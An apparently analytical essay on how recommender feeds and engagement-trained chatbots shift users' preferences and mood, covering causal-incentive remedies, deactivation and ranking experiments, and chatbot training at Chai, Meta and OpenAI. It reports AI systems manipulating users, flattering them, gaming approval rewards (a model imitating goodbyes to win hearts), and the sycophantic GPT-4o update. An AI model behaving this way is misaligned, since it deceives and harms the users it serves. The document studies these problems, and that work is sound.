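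Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a recommender as a diagram of causes and effects. Posts influence opinions, opinions influence clicks, and clicks are the reward. They prove that an incentive to control something can arise only if a chain of arrows runs from the system's decision, through that thing, to its reward. Users' opinions lie on such a chain. The remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made if the feed had not influenced their opinions, so that changing those opinions does not increase the reward. The predictions must leave out the effects of earlier posts. Engineers might do this by training the model on clicks on posts offered one at a time.

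A model of the user's original interests soon goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed. The feed would still show her very little about politics, because its reward comes from a model of her old interests. To update the model, engineers would have to distinguish natural changes in her interests from those the feed induced, which was the original problem.

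A fixed standard does not prevent all influence either. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, which would change his preferences.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) offer a more flexible version. They call part of the world "delicate", as with political beliefs, if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately steering it. The designer trains the system only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. To score a recommendation, the designer replaces the user's future preferences with the preferences the user would have under some default, such as a trusted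 policy, a forecast of natural change, or no change from today.

They illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific objective scores a push as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. A recommender built like this could follow a user's new interest in politics once it appeared, but would gain nothing by creating one.

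Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in a simulated recommender whose users become more interested in whatever they see. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics. The method therefore protects people only if their preferences are "stable", meaning that influence without an aim is unlikely to do harm. If the video that would most interest an angry man would also radicalise him, a system with no incentive to radicalise him would still show it. Carroll and colleagues' penalty would count against that video, because it applies to shifts in preferences whatever their cause.

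### How far real users shift

Two large field experiments offer evidence on whether people's preferences are stable. In the first, the month-long TipTop experiment, 2 million users in India had a random feed while 6 million others kept the usual ranking. This comes close to testing the "natural" baseline on real people. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* reports that users with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts, meaning abusive posts about India's Muslim minority, but were 18% more likely to share the ones they did see. Their political attitudes did not differ detectably from the control group's in a survey able to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. The paper estimates that cutting exposure by 1% reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%, and concludes that existing tastes largely determine behaviour.

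The second experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter had been using the newest-first feed. Those in this group who switched to the ranked feed moved 0.12 SD towards conservative opinions on policy and current events, compared with those who stayed. Switching from the ranked feed to the newest-first feed had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected party loyalty, hostility between the parties or subjective well-being.

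A likely explanation is that people who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, and turning the ranking off does not unfollow those accounts. By the end, their newest-first feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The asymmetry could also arise because people who had chosen the newest-first feed respond differently from those who kept the default.

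The two results are compatible if a feed changes people mainly when they first encounter it and the change then lasts. TipTop's users had already used its personalised feed, so we would expect their attitudes to stay stable during a month without it whether their tastes had always been fixed or the feed had shaped them earlier.

Neither experiment tests whether a recommender shifts preferences because doing so increases engagement. X's effect could come from any feature of its ranking, and opinions about Ukraine differ from tastes in content. A platform could test this directly by randomly assigning users to a myopic or a long-horizon recommender for several months, then showing everyone the same random feed for a few weeks. If the groups still picked different items, the recommenders would have changed what people wanted as well as what they could choose from. Carroll, Chan and colleagues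 note that outsiders need a platform's permission to monitor its effects closely, and that platforms rarely give it because the conclusions might damage their reputations.

### Welcome and unwelcome shifts

Even a perfect measurement of preference shifts would not show which ones to prevent. Ashton and Franklin (2022) criticise all three remedies on this ground in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They write that "causal analysis alone won't cut it", because some users like how a recommender has changed them.

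Two men's feeds might make them both keen on poker videos. One might be delighted with his new hobby, while the other might have been trying to stay away from gambling. The diagram of causes and effects is the same for both. Carroll, Foote and colleagues similarly show that changing only the story in an example, while keeping its formal structure, can turn an influence that seems sinister into one that seems desirable.

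The two men differ in a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin set out four combinations, illustrated here partly with invented examples.

| | Likes it | Dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Is glad to feel that way | Righteous pleasure: loves long walks and is pleased to | Righteous hatred: can't stand cruel jokes and is proud of it |
| Wishes to feel otherwise | Guilty pleasure: enjoys a film but wishes they didn't | Guilty hatred: dislikes exercise and regrets that |

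Clicks help a platform tell whether users like something, but not whether they want to like it. If a feed of beginners' workouts turned a guilty hatred of exercise into enjoyment, a penalty on unusual shifts in preferences would count that against the feed. One of the paper's authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that kept his tastes exactly as they were would do him a small disservice. Ashton and Franklin add that someone with a guilty pleasure doesn't necessarily want to lose it, so a platform would have to ask about that separately.

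People also care how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these attitudes "preference-change preferences". A person might be happy to acquire a taste by learning about something, but object to acquiring it through subliminal cues or addiction. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. This fits the doubts about two-system models that always give priority to reflection.

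Ashton and Franklin propose preference-change consent, in which a recommender that could predict how an item would change a user's preferences would ask for consent before showing it. Film ratings are similar, although they warn about a film's content rather than its effect on the viewer. The platform could also tell users what it has inferred about them, for instance that they like 1970s musicals, and ask whether they recognise the preference as their own.

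Carroll and colleagues' learned model could supply the forecasts if it worked on real people. A harder problem is that a shift in what a user wants may build up over hundreds of recommendations, none of which seems worth asking the user about. It would be more workable to ask about the general direction of a feed, for example by telling users that people who keep these settings usually watch twice as much true crime after three months, and asking whether they want that.

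Ashton and Franklin admit that consent would not end manipulation, because a recommender could shift the meta-preferences first. A feed full of happy gamblers might remove the second man's unease about poker, and he would then sincerely agree to more poker videos. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, since a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. They say it is unknown how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

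### When the standard moves with the treatment

Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant was trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about health, which works better than nagging her. She ends up eating badly and truly content, which would have horrified her at the start.

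A survey taken before and after would record a success. To see what it would miss, suppose a woman could score each of two feeds out of 10, once by her standards in January and again by her standards in December, after a year of using the service.

| | January's feed | December's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Her standards in January | 6 | 3 |
| Her standards in December | 4 | 8 |

The survey shows a gain of 2 points, from 6 in January to 8 in December. She has lost 3 points by her old standards and gained 4 by her new ones. Random assignment could show that the service had caused the higher rating, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because the two groups would be judging by different standards.

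Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a user's preferences count, such as the initial, current or final ones. Every rule either allows some undesirable influence or can forbid nearly all influence. The most cautious rule accepts a system only if it is at least as good as having no system, judged by every set of preferences the user might come to hold. If January's feed represents life without the service, the service fails this test. A course that taught a reluctant man to love opera might also fail it.

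How much this matters depends on what well-being is. For a hedonist, the woman is better off if she feels better, whatever has happened to her tastes. On an objective-list theory, losing friendships or knowledge makes her worse off, even if she approves of the change. Desire theories have the most trouble, because the service helped shape the desires by which it would be judged. Life satisfaction scores have a similar weakness, since people rate their lives by their own standards, which the service may also have changed.

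Researchers can therefore learn more from a trial by also measuring things that depend less on taste, such as sleep. They could ask participants at the start which changes in themselves they would welcome, and ask both groups again at the end. If the groups' final answers differed, the system would have changed its users' meta-preferences too, and their approval would be weak evidence that it had helped them.

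## Experiments that remove the feed or change its ranking

Economists have measured how platforms affect mood by paying randomly chosen people to stop using one for several weeks. Other researchers have let people keep using the platforms but changed which posts they saw.

### Paying people to leave

The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow have led the best-known removal experiments. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), they and two colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and found that well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports a much larger version from the 2020 presidential election. Some of its authors worked for Meta, but the outside academics had the final say over the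 analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

Meta put invitations to the study at the top of people's feeds. The main samples were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults in the United States who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. The researchers randomly picked 27% of them and offered $150 for staying away for six weeks. The others got $25 for staying away for the first week only. Since everyone left for at least a week, both groups thought they were in a deactivation study, which makes it less likely that one group gave the answers it thought the researchers wanted. The study therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away, not the effect of leaving at all.

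Just after the election, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into an index. This is a mood report, though its recall period is far longer than the 24 hours the OECD's guide gives as an example.

Some people in the six-week group logged back in. On a typical day, 15–20% of the group used the platform, compared with about 90% of the other group. To estimate the effect of stopping completely, the researchers in effect divided the difference between the groups by the share of use that the payment removed. For Facebook that share was 0.87, so a difference of about 0.052 SD becomes an effect of 0.060 SD. In the table, positive numbers in the first four rows mean people felt better.

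| Effect of deactivating | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Mood index (SD) | +0.060 | +0.041 |
| Happiness (SD) | +0.064 | +0.044 |
| Depression, reversed (SD) | +0.039 | +0.026 |
| Anxiety, reversed (SD) | +0.028 | +0.024 |
| Time on the platform (minutes a day) | −37 | −20 |
| Time on all phone apps (minutes a day) | −9 | about 0 |

The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers correct for the 61 outcomes they had planned to examine, most of them political.

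Both effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a person from the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness raise well-being by 0.27 SD on average, according to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite. But people's mood worsened by 0.07–0.09 SD around the election, and leaving either platform offset roughly half of that decline or more.

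The last two rows of the table show that people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The mood results therefore mostly compare using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps, such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsers. If those other apps affect mood in a similar way, giving them up along with Facebook and Instagram could have a larger effect than either figure in the table.

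### How much use people would rather avoid

Participants felt slightly better without Facebook, yet they had to be paid to leave it. A lack of self-control could explain this. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tried to measure how much of people's social media use it accounts for. About 2,000 Americans with Android phones installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

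The researchers paid one random group to use these apps less for about three weeks. The group kept using them less after the payments stopped, which is evidence of habit. Another random group, who were not paid to cut back, could set daily time limits on their own use, and they used the apps about 16% less over 12 weeks. A person with perfect self-control would have no reason to set a limit that restricts their use, so the drop is evidence that people expected to use the apps more than they wanted to.

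Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then fitted a mathematical model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This is higher than 16% partly because, in the model, overuse also strengthens the habit, which increases later use.

If the 31% estimate is about right, an engineer who counts all minutes of use as valuable is wrong about nearly a third of them, though most use isn't a lapse of self-control. The estimate doesn't identify which minutes are unwanted and, like the two-system models, it assumes that people's reflective judgement is the best guide to what is good for them.

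### Preferring that everyone leaves

People may also stay on social media because everyone else does. Economists often value a free service by the smallest payment people would accept to give it up, known as willingness to accept. By this measure, social media look very valuable.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) challenged this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on deactivating their accounts for four weeks. If other students stayed, the average student wanted to be paid $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But the same students would pay an average of $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

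These answers are consistent. If a month in which nobody at the university has TikTok is worth $0 to the average student, a month with everyone on TikTok is worth −$28, because the student would pay $28 to have everyone off it. The student would have to be paid $59 to leave alone, so being the only one off TikTok is worth −$28 − $59 = −$87.

| Situation | Value to the average student |
|---|---|
| Nobody is on TikTok | $0 |
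| Everyone is, including the student | −$28 |
| Everyone is, except the student | −$87 |

Joining TikTok is a sensible choice when the other students are already on it, and $59 correctly measures what a student gains by joining. But it doesn't show whether students gain from TikTok's existence, because most of the $59 could be the value of not being left out, a problem TikTok itself creates. A company could raise the figure by making it more painful to be off its platform.

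Users differ more than the averages show. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's are worse off because the product exists, which leaves many who are better off. Students who would pay for everyone to leave may also be expressing a view about what is good for other people. A month without TikTok at one university is limited evidence of what would happen if TikTok didn't exist.

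The finding also makes the deactivation experiments harder to interpret, because people left while nearly all their friends stayed. If missing out lowered their mood, the gain from everyone leaving together would be larger than 0.060 SD. It could be smaller if people who leave alone still benefit from friends who pass on news and invitations from the platform. No experiment has yet removed a large platform from a whole community and measured mood.

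### Meta's own deactivation study

In November 2025 a court unsealed claims about another deactivation study, this one by Meta itself. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes a brief by lawyers for American school districts suing Meta and other companies. According to internal documents quoted in the brief, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves with others less.

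The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and concluded internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One staff researcher disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that keeping quiet about the results would resemble the tobacco industry's conduct. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

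Meta denies burying the study. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped it because the method was flawed. In a fuller reply quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm*, Stone called the work a pilot for a larger project and said it had found only that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. According to Fast Company, Stone implied that the company was disappointed because the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", the influence of people's beliefs on how they feel.

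A serious objection to any deactivation study is that participants know they have left Facebook, so there can be no placebo. Someone who has read for years that Facebook causes misery may well feel relieved after a week away, or say they do. The objection has less force against the election study, because its comparison group also left for a week, but the six-week group still knew they were staying away longer.

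It doesn't show that the result was wrong. Researchers could ask people beforehand what they expect and check whether those who expect no benefit still get one, or they could track sleep with a device as well as asking about mood. A faulty pilot is normally a reason to run a better study. In Meta's favour, it contributed data and staff to a better study that same year, the election study, and the academics have published the results.

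The public can't assess Project Mercury much further, because the brief's quotations give the direction of the effect but not its size or the sample size. When the brief became public, Meta was also asking the court to strike the underlying documents. The direction agrees with the election study, but the effect could be trivial or large enough to be alarming.

### The case against large harms

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that social media greatly harm the typical user. In a 2024 review of the evidence in *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers argues that years of research have found mostly small or mixed associations, and that young people who are already unwell may use social media more, or use them differently.

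Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimates range from 0.02 SD, in a study with 151 people, to 0.47 SD, in a study with 140. Weighted by precision, they average 0.11 SD, nearly twice the Facebook estimate from the election study, which had more participants than all seven combined. This pattern could arise if small studies were easier to publish when their results were striking. Allcott and colleagues also applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data and got answers that were wrong in unpredictable directions, sometimes about whether the effect was good or bad. This is a reason to doubt many alarming studies, and equally to doubt correlational studies that found no effect.

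Those who believe social media does large harm reply that the experiments address a narrower question. NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment* summarises a paper by Jonathan Haidt and Zachary Rausch that distinguishes whether ordinary use is safe for an individual adolescent from whether the arrival of smartphones and constant social media in the early 2010s caused the rise in mental illness that began then. Psychological distress among Americans aged 18–24 worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, and the estimated effect of leaving Instagram is about 17% as large for that age group. Allcott and colleagues warn against concluding that Instagram caused 17% of the decline. One person leaving Instagram for five weeks is very different from a whole generation growing up with it.

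The sceptics seem right about the average adult who quits alone for a few weeks. The experiments don't cover teenagers, because they excluded everyone under 18. They are also weak evidence about people who would never volunteer, because fewer than 1% of those Meta invited completed the study. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble the platform's users, but weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States and western Europe. CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment* describes plans for a trial in many countries, building on pilots with 894 people in three of them.

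### Changing the ranking instead

Deactivation removes friends' photos, groups and advertisements along with the ranking, so it can't show which of them affected people's mood. The ranking can't be responsible for all of Facebook's effects, because there is evidence that Facebook worsened students' mental health before it had a news feed. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, in a study that Allcott and colleagues discuss, used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 and found a decline of 0.085 SD.

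To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to change the ranking and keep everything else the same. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did this on Facebook, X and Reddit without the platforms' help. They held a competition for ranking methods that might improve relations between political opponents, chose three entries and added two methods of their own. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each feed before it appeared, sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server and displayed what the server returned. The comparison group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, with the same delay, so that a slower page could not explain any difference between the groups.

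The analysis covers 9,386 Americans. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but by the last survey, in January, people had used their new rankings for only about three or four months. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD), and a positive number under "experience" or "well-being" is an improvement. An asterisk marks results that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the ranking had no effect.

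| Ranking method | What it did | Polarisation | Experience | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed, for instance, compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats, outrage and fearmongering | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
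| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | Added news from 95 reliable outlets, up to 15% of posts | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

"Polarisation" here means how much more warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters than towards the other party's, and how much more comfortable they are having their own party's supporters as friends. On a 100-point scale, the gap in warmth shrank by about 1.5 points from an average of 40. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so Stray and colleagues describe the change as undoing about two and a half years of growth. The comparison is a bit generous, because the change in warmth alone isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold; only the change in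 the combined index is. About half of the fall came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which isn't obviously good for them.

The paper reports that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. It presents these as averages over all five methods, but they match its separate figures for the two bridging methods almost exactly. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives 0.29 less on Facebook, 0.12 less on Reddit and 0.13 more on X. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, but the other four methods increased it, which counts against the assumption that a platform's own ranking already gets the most use out of people.

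The "experience" index is based on asking people whether, in the past two weeks, they had felt a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something "bad for the world". It got slightly worse, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that this may be because the team had no chance to refine the rankings with users first, or because more news about the other side is simply "a downer". Both methods also added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and Challenging Stereotypes removed other posts to make room. Add News was among the best methods for reducing polarisation and the worst for users' own experience, so an overseer who measured only one of these would have misjudged it.

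Well-being, measured with the World Health Organization's five-item index, did not detectably change. The index asks how often in the past two weeks people felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and whether their days held things that interested them. The team had named well-being in advance as one of its primary outcomes, so the null result comes from a planned test.

### Who stayed, and how much of their feeds changed

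The researchers screened about 255,000 people, and 17,095 installed the extension. Only 9,386 kept it for a week. About 53% of those answered at least one of the two later surveys, and 3,739 people answered the final survey. The trial's public registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), had allowed for as many as 12,000 participants. People dropped out at similar rates whichever ranking they had, so the losses probably didn't bias the comparison much, but they made it less precise. Those who remained may also be unusually tolerant of having researchers rearrange their feeds.

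A larger limitation is that the extension worked only in Chrome on a computer. The researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use that way, but the participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds. The extension recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes of active use a day across the three platforms. Half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so for many the experiment changed perhaps a tenth of what they saw.

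### How small an effect a trial can detect

Suppose two groups of equal size differ by an effect of *d*, in SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a trial needs

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. Detecting the effect of an average psychological intervention, 0.27 SD, takes about 215 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 per group, and 0.03 SD takes about 17,400. Since *d* is squared, an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

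A trial needs fewer people if it also asks everyone the same questions at the start, because much of the difference between people at the end was already there. If answers at the start and the end have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the earlier answers multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, the multiplier is 0.51, so a trial could detect an effect of 0.03 SD with about 8,900 people per group.

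The Ranking Challenge adjusted for earlier answers in a similar way. Its estimate for well-being has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of 0.019 SD. Multiplying this by 2.8, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, gives the smallest effect the trial had an 80% chance of detecting, about 0.053 SD. For a single ranking method, the figure is nearly 0.08 SD. The deactivation study found an improvement of 0.060 SD from giving up Facebook altogether. The trial had only about a 35% chance of detecting an improvement half that size from a better ranking.

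### What the null result can mean

The data are compatible with any average effect on well-being between about −0.040 and +0.034 SD. It is therefore unlikely that the new rankings, as people experienced them, did as much good as quitting Facebook. They could still have raised or lowered average well-being by 0.03 SD, which would be tiny for one person but might matter across hundreds of millions of users.

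The range applies to a change in about 8.5 minutes of browsing a day. Suppose, as an invented example, that changing all 90 minutes of someone's daily use would raise their well-being by 0.2 SD, and that the benefit grows in proportion to time. Changing 8.5 minutes would then raise it by about 0.02 SD, which the trial would most likely miss. The trial therefore can't rule out a 0.2 SD benefit from changing all 90 minutes, but the example isn't evidence for one, because nobody knows whether effects grow in proportion to time.

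Stray and colleagues expect the effects on polarisation to be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because politicians and publishers would adapt to it. Facebook's 2018 change shows that such adaptation happens. But adaptation wouldn't necessarily improve well-being, since publishers might learn to imitate compassion as they once learned to provoke comments.

Another, simpler explanation is that the order of posts has little effect on how adults feel over a fortnight. The Twitter audit found that ranked tweets made readers angrier, but that anger may fade within hours. The null results from Facebook's survey on its "meaningful social interactions" ranking and from the seven-week experiment with X's two feeds support this explanation, and they don't share the Ranking Challenge's weaknesses. Together they make it fairly unlikely that switching between these particular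 rankings has a large average effect on adults' mood.

None of these rankings was designed to protect sleep, reduce envy or help people stop when they wanted to. The Ranking Challenge's methods were mostly aimed at political hostility, so they probably would not have made people feel more rested. In the lecture *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Ceren Budak, one of the trial's designers, lists the choice of outcomes and the reliance on toxicity scores among the difficulties of such work.

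### When the average hides a minority

An average effect near zero can also result from large, opposite effects on different people. The 0.060 SD gain from leaving Facebook could mean that everyone felt very slightly better. It could equally mean that 56% of people gained 0.5 SD and 44% lost 0.5 SD, perhaps because Facebook was their main contact with relatives. A policy that suits the first case would seriously harm that 44% in the second.

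Harm to a small group is particularly easy to miss. In an invented example, a ranking lowers well-being by 0.5 SD, a serious harm, for the 5% of users who have had an eating disorder, and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is −0.025 SD. A trial would need about 25,000 people per group to detect that in a random sample. If the researchers knew in advance to study only users who have had an eating disorder, they would need just 63 per group, and could find each group's 63 among about 1,260 ordinary users.

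It is hard to know in advance which subgroups a feed's ranking will affect. Researchers who test 20 unrelated subgroups at the 5% level have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect even if the ranking has no effect on anyone. They can guard against this by naming the subgroups before they see the data.

Allcott and colleagues chose the subgroups they named in advance for the political questions, and looked at age and gender together only later. They found that leaving Instagram improved the mood of women aged 18–24 by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group. For Facebook, people over 35 gained most. The Instagram result is more credible than a pattern found by trawling the data, because it fits a concern that many people had voiced before the study. But a test for differences between the four age and gender groups falls just short of the usual threshold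 for significance. Neither heavy users nor people who had been unhappier at the start gained significantly more than others, although the 2018 experiment had found larger benefits for unhappier people. So it is hard to guess from common sense which users are vulnerable.

Very large samples and data from phones would help. Platforms have both, which is one argument for making them keep holdout groups. Researchers can also compare how many people in each group have very low scores, as well as comparing averages. The Ranking Challenge reported its well-being results separately by party, race and gender, and found no clear differences. It did not report them by age or initial well-being, but the team recorded both, so it could still check whether the rankings helped or harmed participants who were younger or already doing badly.

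## Chatbots trained on approval and continued use

Training a chatbot on engagement changes the content itself, because the chatbot writes each reply for one reader, whereas a feed can only arrange what other people have made. Chatbots are also the most familiar agentic systems, meaning AI systems that hold conversations or take actions over many steps. Some now book appointments or buy tickets.

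### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company made its chatbot more engaging without paying anyone to judge replies. They used labels from the app's logs to train a smaller second model, the reward model, to predict from the recent conversation whether the user would keep chatting. In one of the best versions, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. At each turn, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

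Suppose a user writes that it is getting late. The candidate replies, with the predicted chance that the user continues the conversation, might be "Sleep well" (15%), "Good night, tell me tomorrow how it went" (25%), "Is something keeping you up?" (60%) and "Wait, I haven't told you my secret" (80%). The app sends the last one, though nobody at the company decided to keep users up late. This outcome is likely because the final reply of every conversation is labelled a failure, even if it is a good-night message that the user liked.

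Chai tested three reward models on new users for 30 days, against the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues had assumed that captivated users would both talk for longer and come back more often. But the model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, and avoiding replies that people rejected improved it about twice as much. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the last two may not really differ. YouTube learned something similar when it stopped ranking by clicks alone. Neither column measures whether users were better off.

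### How Meta trains its characters and its assistant

Chai's chatbot is obsolete, but larger companies now pursue the same goal with better methods. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated aim is to raise engagement "breadth", roughly how often people use the characters, and "depth", how much they use them when they do. Paid annotators pick the more engaging of two replies. Meta trains a reward model on their choices, then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write replies that score well. In week-long live tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

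Meta also tried predicting users' own behaviour, such as replying within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up, but concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model rewarded for thumbs-ups learns to flatter. Meta now uses the predictions only to help select training examples.

The reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. This is a sensible precaution against Goodhart's law when the reward model is faulty, but it does not protect users if the engagement metric is itself faulty. The results cover engagement, tone, refusals and how well characters follow their instructions. They include no measure of users' well-being, although the paper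 lists it among the characters' purposes.

Approval and continued use can mislead in opposite directions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can add to a reply. They chose hearts partly because they predicted retention. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week.

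The most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users give a heart to only about one reply in 1,000, so the gain was about 28 hearts per 100,000 replies. This version also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still typing. Because users tend to give hearts as they leave, the model had learned to imitate the end of a conversation. Rewarding it for longer conversations would have taught it to delay goodbyes instead.

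### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and praised them more than the facts justified. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

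OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, much as a feed's value model combines predictions. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The company's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

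A modest weight on predicted approval can change which reply scores higher. In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot about putting her savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on predicted approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. The total is the main score plus the weighted approval score. If approval has a weight of 0.2, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.86 to 0.76. If the weight is 0.5, the flattering reply does, by 1.00 to 0.95.

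OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The model generally did well on offline tests, which use prepared questions, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but users in a small live trial seemed to like the new version, and the company released it on that basis.

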